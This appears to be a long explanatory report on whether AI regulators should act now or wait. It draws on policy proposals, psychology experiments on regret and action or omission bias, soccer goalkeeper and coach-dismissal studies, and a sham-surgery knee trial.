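Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules now.

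Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. Governments could protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study AI risks. They could also require developers to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, commission independent assessments, monitor systems after release and report serious incidents. To keep developers' documents from becoming a formality, Casper and colleagues would give regulators full versions and the public redacted ones, and let courts compare a company's practices with those of its peers.

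These measures produce evidence, like the rule in the worked case that was worth up to 14.2. Casper and colleagues argue that the burden would be light, partly because large developers have already promised to do much of this work, but they do not measure the burden. They also do not show that the reports would reveal the dangers that matter, and a long safety document can miss obvious risks, as the Nimrod's did.

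In 2024 a group led by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani argued that any "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. Casper and colleagues criticized the group's research milestones as too vague. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) moved closer to Casper and colleagues' position. It argued that policy should also help to generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts should prompt governments to speed up that work.

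### The case for restraint

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues in detail against committing to strict rules early, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology and rules are hard to change once in place. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. The bill that Newsom vetoed would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and updating that threshold would have taken a new bill. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

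Early rules may also burden useful work. Winter and Bullock argue that heavy regulation made nuclear power uncompetitive and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. They add that restrictions in democracies might leave AI research to authoritarian states, and that advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

In the worked case, the weak measure has a net gain of only 5, so an unforeseen burden of 6 on useful work would make it worse than doing nothing. If the measure also locks in, officials give up the chance to do better. At a q of 20%, an official who adopts it permanently gets 5 when 19.2 was available. This looks like action bias, although an official who expected no better measure to arrive would be acting reasonably.

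Winter and Bullock's examples have the same weakness as the tobacco precedent because they come from history with the outcome already known. A fuller count would include early rules that worked. Waiting also works only if the better measure arrives in time. If a real threat has a 20% chance of striking each year, waiting is better than acting now only if the better measure is ready within seven years, or within two years if the annual chance is 50%.

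### Building capacity before choosing rules

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now and prepare to regulate it well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They recommend this because they think AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and nobody knows what its dangers will be. They also think some government oversight will be inevitable, and that building the institutions for it will take years.

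It includes reporting and transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against model theft, and faster hiring of experts. Some of these measures would require little work from companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also favor "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs, and leaving technical definitions to agencies, which can update them faster than a legislature can.

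Governments can also prepare for a change in political mood. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone suggests drafting rules that are not politically feasible today, so that they are ready if an incident raises concern. This could help with the problem McConnell describes, in which governments under pressure adopt placebo policies because they have nothing better ready.

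In the worked case, capacity turns waiting into waiting with study and makes the better measure possible. Officials should pay up to 14.2 for it when q is 20%. Winter and Bullock go much further, arguing that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. This follows only if the stakes are enormous and the money has no better use. A 5% chance of a small improvement may not be worth funding if the same money could pay for a more promising safeguard.

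A government with new powers may also use them too soon. Winter and Bullock consider this "hammer" objection legitimate and rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, concedes that libertarians may distrust the strategy and that people confident in strict regulation will find it too weak. In the worked case, overuse does limited damage. If officials waited a year and then bought the better measure without checking whether the threat was real, they would still gain 12.2 if q is 20%, more than twice the gain from acting now. The damage would be greater if they bought something much more expensive.

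A government might also build the capacity and then fail to use it. When q is 20%, waiting is better than acting now only if the government would respond to a clear finding at least 26% of the time. An if-then rule can make a response more likely, because officials commit before they know which company or product the finding will affect. But if the rule's trigger is a test that cannot detect the danger, the government will keep waiting however much it has spent on preparation.

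## Survey experiments on the preference for acting

Officials choosing between a new AI rule and a delay may imagine how they would feel if either went badly. Psychologists study such choices mainly with short written scenarios, asking people what they would choose or how much a character would regret a decision. In a scenario, researchers can make the consequences of acting and waiting exactly equal, or make one option clearly better, which is rarely possible with real decisions. But participants have nothing at stake, and many are students.

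### Regret and what people consider normal

In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors to study participants. Paul owned shares in company A, considered switching to company B and decided against it. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. Each later learned that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had chosen differently. A large majority of participants expected George, who had acted, to feel more regret.

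Kahneman and Dale Miller developed an explanation, norm theory, in 1986. After a bad result, people imagine how things might have gone otherwise, and the more easily they can do this, the more regret they feel. It is easier when the result followed something unusual, because they can mentally replace the unusual event with what normally happens. Keeping one's shares is normal, so losing money by switching feels worse than losing it by keeping them. Where acting is normal, the theory predicts more regret over a failure to act.

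In *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, Kutscher and Feldman repeated three classic experiments with a total of 684 people. They again found that people associate more regret with a bad result when it follows an exception to someone's usual behavior.

"Normal" can refer to a person's past behavior, to what the situation leads people to expect, or to social norms. Feldman separated these meanings in four experiments with 1,219 people and found that each had a distinct effect on regret. The meanings can also conflict, as when an agency that has never blocked the release of an AI model may regard waiting as normal while the public expects it to act.

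Expected regret also depends on whether a person already has a commitment. Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023), in *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, recruited 215 Iranians and analyzed the answers of the 162 who had understood all the scenarios. When characters already had an investment, a job or a similar commitment, participants expected more regret from those who changed it than from those who kept it (d = 0.58, where d is the difference in standard deviations). When characters started with no commitment, participants did not clearly expect more regret from those who took one up than from those who did nothing (d = 0.16). If this holds for AI, fear of regret should discourage a company from withdrawing a model it has released more than it discourages a government from writing its first AI rule.

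### After a bad result

People often decide what to do after something has gone wrong. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) studied such decisions in four experiments with Dutch students, reported in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*. In the basic scenario, two soccer teams have each lost their last match 4–0. One coach fields three new players in the next match, and the other changes nothing. Both teams lose 3–0. Other students read that both teams had won their last match, or read nothing about that match. The table combines the answers of 390 students in three of the experiments.

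| Last match | Expected more regret from the coach who changed the team | Expected more regret from the coach who kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 9% |
| No information | 78% | 22% |
| Lost | 31% | 69% |

The researchers think people feel more regret when they feel more responsible. In one experiment, 75 students rated the coaches' responsibility from 1 to 7. When the team had lost its previous match, they gave the coach who changed nothing 5.2 on average and the coach who made changes 3.2. When the team had won, the ratings were 2.9 and 4.6. Once the researchers accounted for responsibility, the previous result no longer predicted regret. But responsibility may not explain everything, because students who knew nothing about the previous match held both coaches equally responsible and still expected somewhat more regret from the one who had made changes.

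An earlier defeat did not always have this effect. In an experiment, 100 students considered two amateur teams that had lost either to other amateurs or to leading professionals. When the teams had lost to amateurs, 38 of 50 students expected more regret from the coach who then changed nothing, compared with 27 of 50 when the teams had lost to professionals. A coach can learn little from a loss to professionals about whether the team needs changing.

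In the last experiment, Zeelenberg and colleagues also asked 150 students about disappointment. Of the 50 told about an earlier loss, 37 expected the coach who had changed the team to be more disappointed, although most expected that coach to feel less regret. The students thought that changing the team raised hopes of winning. A government that passes an AI law after an accident might similarly avoid regret over doing nothing but be more disappointed if another accident follows.

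These experiments suggest a motive for action bias but do not demonstrate the bias. The students never learned whether new players would improve a team's chances, and after a heavy defeat a change may well be sensible. They also predicted other people's feelings. When asked about their own regrets from the past week, people named actions and inactions equally often. Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest that people usually know why they made their own decisions and can defend them, whereas the scenarios give no reasons for the decisions they describe.

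Regret may also change with time. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found in 1994 that people looking back over longer periods regretted what they had failed to do more than what they had done. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one later replication attempt, which supported three of the original studies, with weaker effects, but not a fourth.

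Putting off a decision may not protect people from regret. *Decision avoidance and post decision regret* combined 59 estimates from 13 papers on ways of avoiding a decision, such as postponing it, handing it to someone else or keeping the status quo. Avoidance reduced regret by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.063). Of these methods, only keeping the status quo reliably reduced regret.

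### Choosing an action that makes things worse

Experiments provide more direct evidence of action bias when participants choose for themselves and researchers have made acting the worse option.

In Patt and Zeckhauser's surveys, people could either improve one environmental site or prevent another from deteriorating. They tended to choose the improvement, even though the wording made it arbitrary which site would improve and which would stay the same. Both options were actions, so this choice shows a preference for producing gains over preventing losses. A funder who would rather start a new AI safety project than keep an equally useful one from closing would show a similar preference. Patt and Zeckhauser also found a stronger form of action bias, in which people chose to produce a gain even though it meant imposing a loss.

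Fagerlin and colleagues (2005), in *Cure me even if it kills me*, tested whether people would choose a cancer treatment that lowered their chance of survival. They questioned 112 prospective jurors at a Philadelphia courthouse and 218 visitors to a Detroit airport. Participants imagined that they had cancer and could either accept a treatment or do nothing. The researchers randomly varied whether the treatment was medication or surgery, and whether it raised or lowered the chance of survival. When the treatment lowered the chance of survival, 65% of those offered surgery and 38% of those offered medication still accepted it.

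Lacey, Lacey and colleagues (2023), in *Context Matters*, asked 1,055 people to choose between surgery and watchful waiting for a hypothetical cancer. For some participants surgery had the lower death rate, and for others waiting did. Most people chose surgery in both cases, 71% when it was safer and 58% when it was more dangerous.

| Treatment | Chose it when it improved survival | Chose it when it reduced survival |
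|---|---|---|
| Medication (Fagerlin and colleagues) | 73% | 38% |
| Surgery (Fagerlin and colleagues) | 90% | 65% |
| Surgery (Lacey and colleagues) | 71% | 58% |

These figures also show that some people would refuse a treatment that improved their chances. If nobody becomes less willing to have surgery when it becomes safer, then 58% of the participants in Lacey and colleagues' study would choose surgery whichever option had the lower death rate, 29% would wait in either case, and 13% would switch to whichever was safer. On the same assumption, 65% of the people to whom Fagerlin and colleagues offered surgery would always accept it and 10% would always refuse. For medication, 38% would always accept and 27% would always refuse. The preference for acting is clear for surgery but much less so for medication.

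Some of these choices may not be mistakes. People may care about things other than survival, such as relief from living with an untreated cancer. They may also doubt the death rates, or assume that a doctor who offers surgery thinks it will help. That assumption is often sensible, but relying on it when the figures contradict it would fit Patt and Zeckhauser's account of action bias.

Thorpe, Sirota and colleagues (2020) ran a stricter test in *Action bias in the public's clinically inappropriate expectations for antibiotics*, using a treatment that had no benefit. In two experiments, 424 and 434 participants imagined having an infection and chose between taking antibiotics and resting. All learned that a virus had caused the infection. Some also learned that antibiotics would not work and could harm them. About 10% of these fully informed participants still wanted antibiotics.

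Thorpe's thesis, *The role of information in the reduction of clinically inappropriate expectations of antibiotics* (2019), describes a warning in the first experiment that was hard to misunderstand. In the scenario, a blood test had confirmed the virus, and the doctor explained that antibiotics would not help patients recover any sooner than doing nothing and might cause diarrhea, vomiting and a rash. Thorpe also removed 24 participants who had finished suspiciously quickly, although some who remained may still have read carelessly.

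Participants who had received the full warning then rated their agreement with statements about four possible reasons for their choice: a preference for action, a belief that most people would take antibiotics, distrust of the doctor, and a tendency to ignore information. Choosing antibiotics was associated with the preference for action. This does not establish that the preference caused the choice, because participants may have justified their choice afterward by saying that they prefer to act.

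Thorpe and colleagues tried to test whether people wanted antibiotics because taking them felt like doing something. If so, presenting rest as an active treatment should have made it more attractive. In one follow-up study, 150 people judged whether various treatment options were actions or inactions. In another, with 732 people, presenting rest as active did not significantly reduce the demand for antibiotics, and about 10% still wanted them. The description may not have changed how people thought about resting, or the preference for action may not have been their main reason for wanting antibiotics.

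Even so, about 90% of fully informed participants chose to rest, so clear information about the consequences may prevent most action bias of this kind. In a separate experiment on ear infections, Thorpe found that full information lowered the average expectation rating for antibiotics from 3.92 to 2.17. Describing the doctor as warm and competent lowered it much less, from 3.21 to 2.89. Officials rarely have such clear information about an AI measure.

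### Rating actions when the results are unknown

When people know nothing about the results of an action, they may assume the results are good. *Are actions better than inactions?* (Sunderrajan and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments that tested this. In the first, 465 Americans imagined either flipping a switch or not flipping it. Some learned that this had saved or wasted energy, while others learned nothing about the result.

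In the first three experiments, participants rated actions more favorably than inactions. They were told nothing about the results, but they expected actions to turn out better and saw them as more intentional. The expected results contributed more to the favorable ratings than the perceived intention did. In the fourth experiment, participants also chose actions more often than inactions.

Sunderrajan and Albarracín mention an example from Reddit, which in April 2015 put up a button and a 60-second timer that restarted whenever anyone pressed the button. The timer took two months to reach zero. Curiosity could explain why people kept pressing as well as a preference for acting could.

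This tendency could lead people to mistake visible activity for risk reduction. Someone who hears that an AI company commissioned an audit, but not what the audit found or changed, may assume that it made the company's models safer, even if the company has not been dishonest. But flipping an imaginary switch has no real consequences, and people may be more skeptical about a company that profits from their trust. An experiment could test this by describing a company that either did or did not commission an audit, and telling only some participants what the audit changed.

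### Evidence for the opposite bias

Other experiments have found omission bias. Spranca and colleagues described characters who caused the same harm on purpose, either by acting or by failing to act. Participants often judged the action to be worse. A few would accept greater harm to avoid acting.

Critics objected that participants in many of these studies had compared the two versions side by side, which could have drawn their attention to the difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated one of the original experiments with 313 Americans and showed each person only one version of each story. In one story, set the night before a tennis final, John knows that a salad dressing will make his opponent ill. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing when his opponent orders it.

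Participants judged the harmful action to be more immoral than the failure to act (d = 0.45 to 0.47) and held the character more responsible for it (d = 0.40 to 0.53). The effect therefore does not depend on comparing the two directly. However, participants expected slightly more regret from characters who had failed to act, the opposite of what the investor scenario would suggest. This may be because the characters meant to cause harm. Participants saw more intent in actions than in failures to act, and those who saw more intent expected less regret.

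In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples in a meta-analysis. They estimated that people judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions, a tendency called omission bias, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a harmful action would be harsher than a randomly chosen rating of an equally harmful omission about 62% of the time (54% to 71% across the interval), where 50% would mean no bias. Some tests indicated that journals had published too few studies with weak results, which would make the estimate too high, but the effect survived most corrections.

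The omission effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. In a laboratory experiment on generosity, *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found no omission effect in people's own choices. It also describes earlier work by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, in which people dividing money could let a selfish default take effect, although a better option was available. They did so more often when someone could punish them. People may therefore prefer omissions partly because they expect others to judge them less harshly. An official who fears blame for a harmful AI rule might likewise keep delaying it, even without a personal dislike of acting.

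### When each bias is more likely

Norm theory and the experiments suggest that people lean toward acting when something has recently gone wrong, when they think the failure shows a need for change, and when their role requires them to respond. Zeelenberg and colleagues give the example of firefighters, who would probably face more blame for ignoring a fire than for fighting it badly. The type of action also seems to matter, since people accepted harmful surgery more readily than harmful medication.

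People lean toward inaction when things have gone well, when acting would reverse an earlier choice, and when acting would directly harm someone. In health decisions, people may favor either action or inaction. Sepehrinia and colleagues cite studies in which people expected to regret missing a vaccination more than getting one. Early research on omission bias, by contrast, found that some parents would accept a higher risk of a child dying from a disease to avoid a smaller risk of death from its vaccine. Doctors and public health authorities can make vaccination seem normal, but a parent who thinks mainly about side effects may see it as causing harm.

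These conditions suggest that the same official could err in both directions. Before a serious AI accident, a rule that would close down a popular product might seem unusual and harmful, and the official might wait too long. After an accident, doing nothing might seem unusual, and the official might adopt a rule that does more harm than good. Officials who believe that existing safeguards caused or permitted the accident should feel more pressure to act than those who regard it as bad luck, just as the students distinguished between losing to amateurs and losing to professionals.

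Acting more often after an accident shows bias only if people act more than the new evidence of danger justifies.

### Officials, voters and AI

Officials decide for other people, which may make them more willing to act. Scientific American reports an experiment led by Brian Zikmund-Fisher in which participants decided about a vaccine either for themselves or in the role of a parent, a doctor or a medical director. Participants in all three roles chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves. The pattern was similar for chemotherapy. The meta-analysis by Yeung and colleagues also found some signs that omission bias depends on the decision-maker's responsibilities and on whether people judge themselves or others, but it included too few studies to be sure. Participants playing a medical director also face none of the publicity or legal risk of the real job.

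One study did include experienced policymakers, all with graduate degrees. Emily Ho, a psychology researcher, and her colleagues asked them and members of the public to rate a carbon tax and a nudge, a small change in how choices are presented that encourages people to use less energy. Both groups rated the two as equally effective, according to WSKG (2019), although the tax reduces emissions much more.

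This is evidence that officials can overestimate a weak measure, but not that they prefer acting to waiting, since both options were actions. Ho suggested that people who have supported one policy may feel no need to support another, a tendency known as single-action bias. If so, a weak AI measure could increase risk by making its supporters less interested in a stronger one. Testing this would require asking people about the stronger measure both with and without the weak one on offer.

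The survey experiment by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor shows little about how voters would treat a politician who had good reasons for waiting, because disaster preparedness and relief are both forms of action.

None of these experiments concerned AI, and none asked serving officials or voters to choose between acting on a danger and waiting. Researchers could adapt the cancer experiments by describing a proposed AI safeguard to officials, giving its cost and the expected harm with and without it, and randomly varying whether acting or waiting was better. Some officials would also read about a recent accident that did not change those figures, and some would be told that their decision would become public. If the accident led more officials to choose the safeguard even when it was the worse option, that would be evidence of action bias. If publicity had the same effect, concern for appearances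 would be a more likely explanation. Officials who refused the safeguard even when it was clearly better would be making the opposite error.

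## Field studies of goalkeepers and dismissed coaches

The participants in these experiments lost nothing if they chose badly. In professional soccer, experienced people choose between acting and waiting with a lot of money at stake, and the results are public. Researchers have studied goalkeepers deciding whether to jump during a penalty kick, and clubs deciding whether to dismiss a coach after a run of poor results.

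### Why goalkeepers jump

In a penalty kick, a player shoots from 11 meters with only the goalkeeper to beat. The ball reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper usually has to choose between jumping left, jumping right and staying in the center at about the moment of the kick. For *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007), Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues collected recordings of 311 penalties from top leagues and championships. Three judges noted where each ball went and what the goalkeeper did. The researchers excluded 18 shots that missed the goal and seven on which the judges disagreed widely, leaving 286 kicks. The table gives the number of saves in each situation, with left and right from the goalkeeper's point of view.

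| Direction of kick | Goalkeeper jumped left | Goalkeeper stayed | Goalkeeper jumped right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 16 of 54 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 37 |
| Center | 4 of 41 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 31 |
| Right | 0 of 46 | 0 of 7 | 15 of 59 |
| All kicks | 20 of 141 (14.2%) | 6 of 18 (33.3%) | 16 of 127 (12.6%) |

Goalkeepers stayed in the center for only 6.3% of the penalty kicks, although 28.7% of the kicks went there. They saved 33% of the kicks when they stayed and about 13% when they jumped, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.02). Bar-Eli and colleagues concluded that goalkeepers would do best to stay and that action bias makes them jump. They used norm theory to explain the bias. Because goalkeepers normally jump, one who stays and concedes a goal may feel that he did nothing to prevent it, while one who jumps can tell himself that he did his best.

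To test this explanation, the researchers questioned 32 of Israel's top goalkeepers. Twenty-five considered jumping more normal than staying. Seventeen said they would feel equally bad about a goal whatever they had done, 15 of them as bad as the scale allowed. Of the others, 11 said they would feel worse after staying and four said they would feel worse after jumping (p = 0.07). So the survey supports the claim that jumping is the norm, but is only weak evidence that regret makes goalkeepers jump.

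The save rate for staying is also uncertain, because it is based on 18 kicks. Ten of those went to the center, about twice the usual share. If 28.7% of kicks go to the center and a goalkeeper who stays stops 60% of them, he will save about 17% of all kicks, compared with 12% for jumping left and 11% for jumping right. But the 60% is based on only ten kicks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%, so the true save rate for staying could be from 9% to 24%. Staying may well have been the better choice against these kickers, but the data do not establish it.

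### What happens when kickers adapt

Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledged that if goalkeepers always stayed in the center, kickers would start aiming at the sides. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009), published by the sociology institute of the University of Munich, argues that their main mistake was to treat the kickers' behavior as fixed. It reanalyzes their data and adds 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga and data from two earlier studies. It finds that goalkeepers behave very close to optimally on average once the analysis includes the kickers' responses. On this account, jumping is a rule of thumb that helps goalkeepers save penalties.

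The save rates in the table are enough to calculate how often a goalkeeper should stay when kickers can adapt. Let L, C and R be the probabilities that he jumps left, stays and jumps right. His chance of a save is then:

- 0.296L if the kick goes left
- 0.098L + 0.6C + 0.032R if it goes to the center
- 0.254R if it goes right

If one of these chances were lower than the others, kickers would aim in that direction more often, so the three are equal in equilibrium. Because L, C and R must add up to 1, the goalkeeper should stay 11.0% of the time, which saves 12.2% of kicks wherever they go. The same reasoning gives the kickers' best mix. *Do soccer players play the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium?* (Azar and Bar-Eli, 2010) obtained the same probabilities from the same 286 kicks.

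| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeepers, observed | 49.3% | 6.3% | 44.4% |
| Goalkeepers, equilibrium | 41.1% | 11.0% | 47.9% |
| Kickers, observed | 32.2% | 28.7% | 39.2% |
| Kickers, equilibrium | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

The gap between 6.3% and 11.0% amounts to about 14 of the 286 kicks. Its size depends heavily on the ten center kicks for which the goalkeeper stayed. Goalkeepers saved six of these. If they had saved eight, the equilibrium share would be 8.5%, and if they had saved four, it would be 15.7%. By the same calculation, a goalkeeper who switched from the observed mix to the equilibrium mix would make only about one more save in every 550 penalties, as long as kickers kept aiming as they did in the data.

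Azar and Bar-Eli, who both worked on the original study, suggest that goalkeepers may have an action bias, but only a small one. The equilibrium predicted the combinations of kicks and jumps better than any alternative they tried, such as the assumption that players choose each direction equally often.

Their paper also contains evidence for a different explanation. They asked 21 of Israel's best goalkeepers where penalties go, and on average the goalkeepers estimated that only 10.4% go to the center. If that were right, staying would save about 6% of kicks and jumping about 13%. Goalkeepers who believe this have a good reason to jump, even if they have no preference for action. Their mistake would be factual, and better statistics might correct it.

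Singh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Replication*, repeated the study and again found that goalkeepers usually jump, but concluded that jumping is no worse than staying and that its frequency does not indicate a bias. They used penalties from World Cup matches, in which goalkeepers had statistically similar chances of a save whether they jumped or stayed, according to van Ours and van Tuijl (2026), in *Performing under Pressure*. FORRT's database entry for *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* lists the replication as "statistically successful but flawed". It is therefore not well established that the habit of jumping is a bias that leads to fewer saves.

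The equilibrium calculation treats the two players' choices as independent. *Stop Guessing* (Bransen, Janssen and Davis, 2025) calls this assumption unrealistic, because some goalkeepers respond to the kicker's movements and some kickers respond to the goalkeeper's. A goalkeeper who commits early may leave one side open to a kicker who is watching, while one who waits may learn something from the kicker's approach. Goalkeepers therefore also have to decide when to act, and that decision is closer to the choice between an immediate AI rule and a period of study.

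### Attackers who adapt

Criminals who use AI for fraud or cyberattacks can adapt to safeguards much as kickers adapt to goalkeepers, so judging a safeguard only by today's attacks is misleading. A goalkeeper who always stayed in the center would save about 17% of kicks at first, but none once kickers aimed only at the sides. Similarly, a company that moved all its reviewers to the most common method of misuse might block many attempts in the first month, then find that attackers had switched to another method.

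Dropping a safeguard because it rarely stops anything would also be a mistake. In equilibrium, the goalkeeper stays in the center for only one kick in nine. If he always jumped, kickers could aim at the center and he would save about 6% of their shots, half as many as before. Likewise, few attackers may try a route because they expect the company to guard it. An evaluator who counted only blocked attempts would miss this benefit.

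Attackers can adapt only to what they know or can discover by trial and error. Soccer teams keep records of how opposing players behave in penalties, so a goalkeeper with a fixed habit will not surprise kickers for long. Azar and Bar-Eli mention that tax authorities may choose at random whom to audit, so that taxpayers can't know when it is safe to cheat. A regulator could pick AI companies for inspection at random for the same reason. It could tell the public about the inspections as long as it kept their timing and targets secret beforehand.

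This reasoning applies less to dangers that no opponent controls. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice because of a flaw in its training, its errors will not usually change in response to a new safeguard. For such dangers, officials can rely more on how often harm occurred in the past, although that frequency may change as people use AI in new ways.

### Coaches dismissed after a slump

Students in Zeelenberg and colleagues' study expected a coach who changed nothing after a heavy defeat to feel more regret than one who made changes. Soccer clubs face a similar choice when they decide whether to replace their coach. Van Ours and van Tuijl (2016), in *In-season head-coach dismissals and the performance of professional football teams*, studied 14 seasons of the top Dutch league and found that teams did better after replacing their coach mid-season. But teams that kept their coach through similar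 slumps also recovered, so van Ours and van Tuijl concluded that replacing the coach does not improve a team's performance.

Both groups recovered because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a team always has a 40% chance of winning a match, a 20% chance of drawing and a 40% chance of losing. With three points for a win and one for a draw, it averages seven points over five matches. In about 6% of five-match spells, it will earn two points or fewer, with an average of 1.25. If the club dismisses the coach after every such spell, the team will still average seven points over the next five matches. The new coach will seem to have greatly improved the team, although its chances in each match never changed.

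Van Ours (2026), in *Dust in the Wind*, repeated the comparison with newer data. Over seven seasons, Dutch clubs replaced their coach before the season ended in 31 of 126 cases. Van Ours used bookmakers' odds, which account for the strength of a team's opponents, to calculate each team's expected points. Where possible, he matched each replacement with a season in which the same club had been about equally disappointing but kept its coach.

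| Change in points per match | After a replacement | After a similar slump without one |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for home matches | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| Also adjusted for bookmakers' expectations | +0.27 | +0.34 |

Neither difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the study is too small to rule out a modest effect. A rough calculation from van Ours's second comparison puts the effect of replacing a coach between a loss of 0.33 points per match and a gain of 0.19. A gain of that size would be worth about three points over half a season, which could keep a club from dropping to a lower league.

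Clubs also choose which coaches to keep. If a board keeps its coach because several injured players are about to return, the team will probably recover faster than a team with no such players returning. The comparison would then make dismissals look less useful than they are, but it is still much better than comparing a team's results before and after a dismissal.

Other research has also mostly found a small average effect or none. Van Ours cites a 2023 review of 24 studies, some of which found small short-term improvements and others none. One German study found that a new coach helped teams whose players were of similar quality, perhaps because more of the players had a chance of winning a place in the team. Outside sport, a 2013 meta-analysis of research on dismissed top executives found no statistically significant average effect.

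### Why clubs dismiss coaches anyway

Some clubs seem to dismiss coaches because of bad luck. Van Ours estimated how well teams had played from the quality of the scoring chances in each match. Points from the last three matches helped to predict whether a club would replace its coach, but the quality of play in those matches did not improve the prediction once points were taken into account. A shot that hit the post instead of going in could therefore contribute to a dismissal. Over the whole season, however, clubs responded to the quality of play as well as to points.

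In 1964, William Gamson and Norman Scotch described coaches' dismissals as ritual scapegoating, which calms the people involved and appeases spectators without necessarily improving the team. On this account, a club dismisses its coach partly to be seen responding to failure. But the board may sincerely believe that dismissals work, because it has mistaken regression to the mean for the effect of earlier ones.

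A club that dismisses its coach may also be taking a sensible gamble. In van Ours's model, a coach's ability lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and a club makes no profit if the ability falls below some minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.6 and the present coach's ability is 0.55. A new coach will have an average ability of only 0.5, but a 40% chance of reaching the minimum, while the present coach has none. The club should therefore replace a coach who is better than average. This is not action bias, even if most such replacements fail, because replacing the coach has the better expected result. The argument depends on the club having little to lose if the new coach is worse. A government could not use it to defend an AI measure that might work but might also make a disaster more likely.

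### Judging a measure adopted after a bad period

Governments often act after an unusually bad period, so their measures can seem to work for the same reason. Suppose that AI systems cause an average of four serious incidents per quarter in some country, that the incidents occur independently and that the underlying danger does not change. The government adopts a new rule after any quarter with eight or more incidents. Those quarters will average 8.7 incidents and the quarters that follow will average four, so a useless rule will appear to cut incidents by more than half.

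Doing nothing would look just as successful, and a minister who had ignored the bad quarter could claim that the problem had solved itself. If the government relaxed its rules after a quarter with at most one incident, the change would probably look harmful, because incidents would probably rise in the next quarter even if the old rules had never prevented any.

For AI, a bad quarter may also be a sign that the danger is growing. Suppose wider use would have raised the average from four incidents a quarter to ten, and the new rule halves this to five. Incidents will then be more frequent than in a normal quarter before the rule, although the rule prevents five every quarter. An official who dismissed the bad quarter as bad luck would have made a serious mistake. Comparing the country with others that had a similar bad period and similar growth in AI use, but no new rule, would help separate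 the effect of the rule from luck and from a growing danger.

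## Medical trials that compare treatment with waiting or sham surgery

A soccer club decides when to dismiss its coach, so clubs that act may differ from clubs that wait. Medical researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning patients to treatment or waiting. With enough patients, the groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so any later difference between them will come from the treatment or chance.

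### What sham surgery adds

Patients who have had an operation expect to feel better, and may report less pain for that reason alone. Those who hoped for surgery but received exercises may be disappointed and report more pain. Researchers can control for these expectations by giving the comparison group sham surgery, in which the surgeon imitates the operation but leaves out the part that is supposed to work. If patients don't know which operation they had, expectations will be similar in both groups.

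A Finnish trial called FIDELITY tested one of the most common orthopedic operations against sham surgery. In the operation, surgeons insert a camera into the knee and trim a torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage that cushions the joint. The 146 participants were 35 to 65 years old and had tears caused by wear, with symptoms that other treatment had not relieved (Sihvonen, Paavola and colleagues, 2020, *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear*). After the surgeon examined the inside of each knee, a sealed envelope determined whether the patient would have the real operation (70 people) or the sham (76). According to Sensible Medicine's *Bravery (and Humility) is Needed to do Proper Medical Science*, surgeons performing the sham asked for the usual instruments, moved the knee about, pressed a shaver without its blade against the kneecap, used suction and kept the patient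 in the operating room for the usual time.

The researchers also guarded against their own preferences. Before learning which group had had the real operation, they agreed in writing how they would interpret the results in either case.

Five years later, 81% of the people who had the real operation said their knee was better, as did 88% of the sham group. A surgeon who saw only the first group would think the operation worked very well. People tend to seek surgery when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would have improved anyway. Expectations and the exercises that both groups received may also have helped. FIDELITY cannot separate these causes, because every participant had some kind of operation.

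The ten-year results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2026. Of the 146 participants, 133 completed the follow-up (HealthDay, 2026). The table combines these results with some from the fifth year.

| Result | Real surgery | Sham surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Said the knee was better (5 years) | 81% | 88% |
| Catching or locking in the knee (5 years) | 29% | 12% |
| Arthritis had progressed on X-rays (10 years) | 81% | 70% |
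| Knee replacement or bone realignment (10 years) | 12% | 4% |

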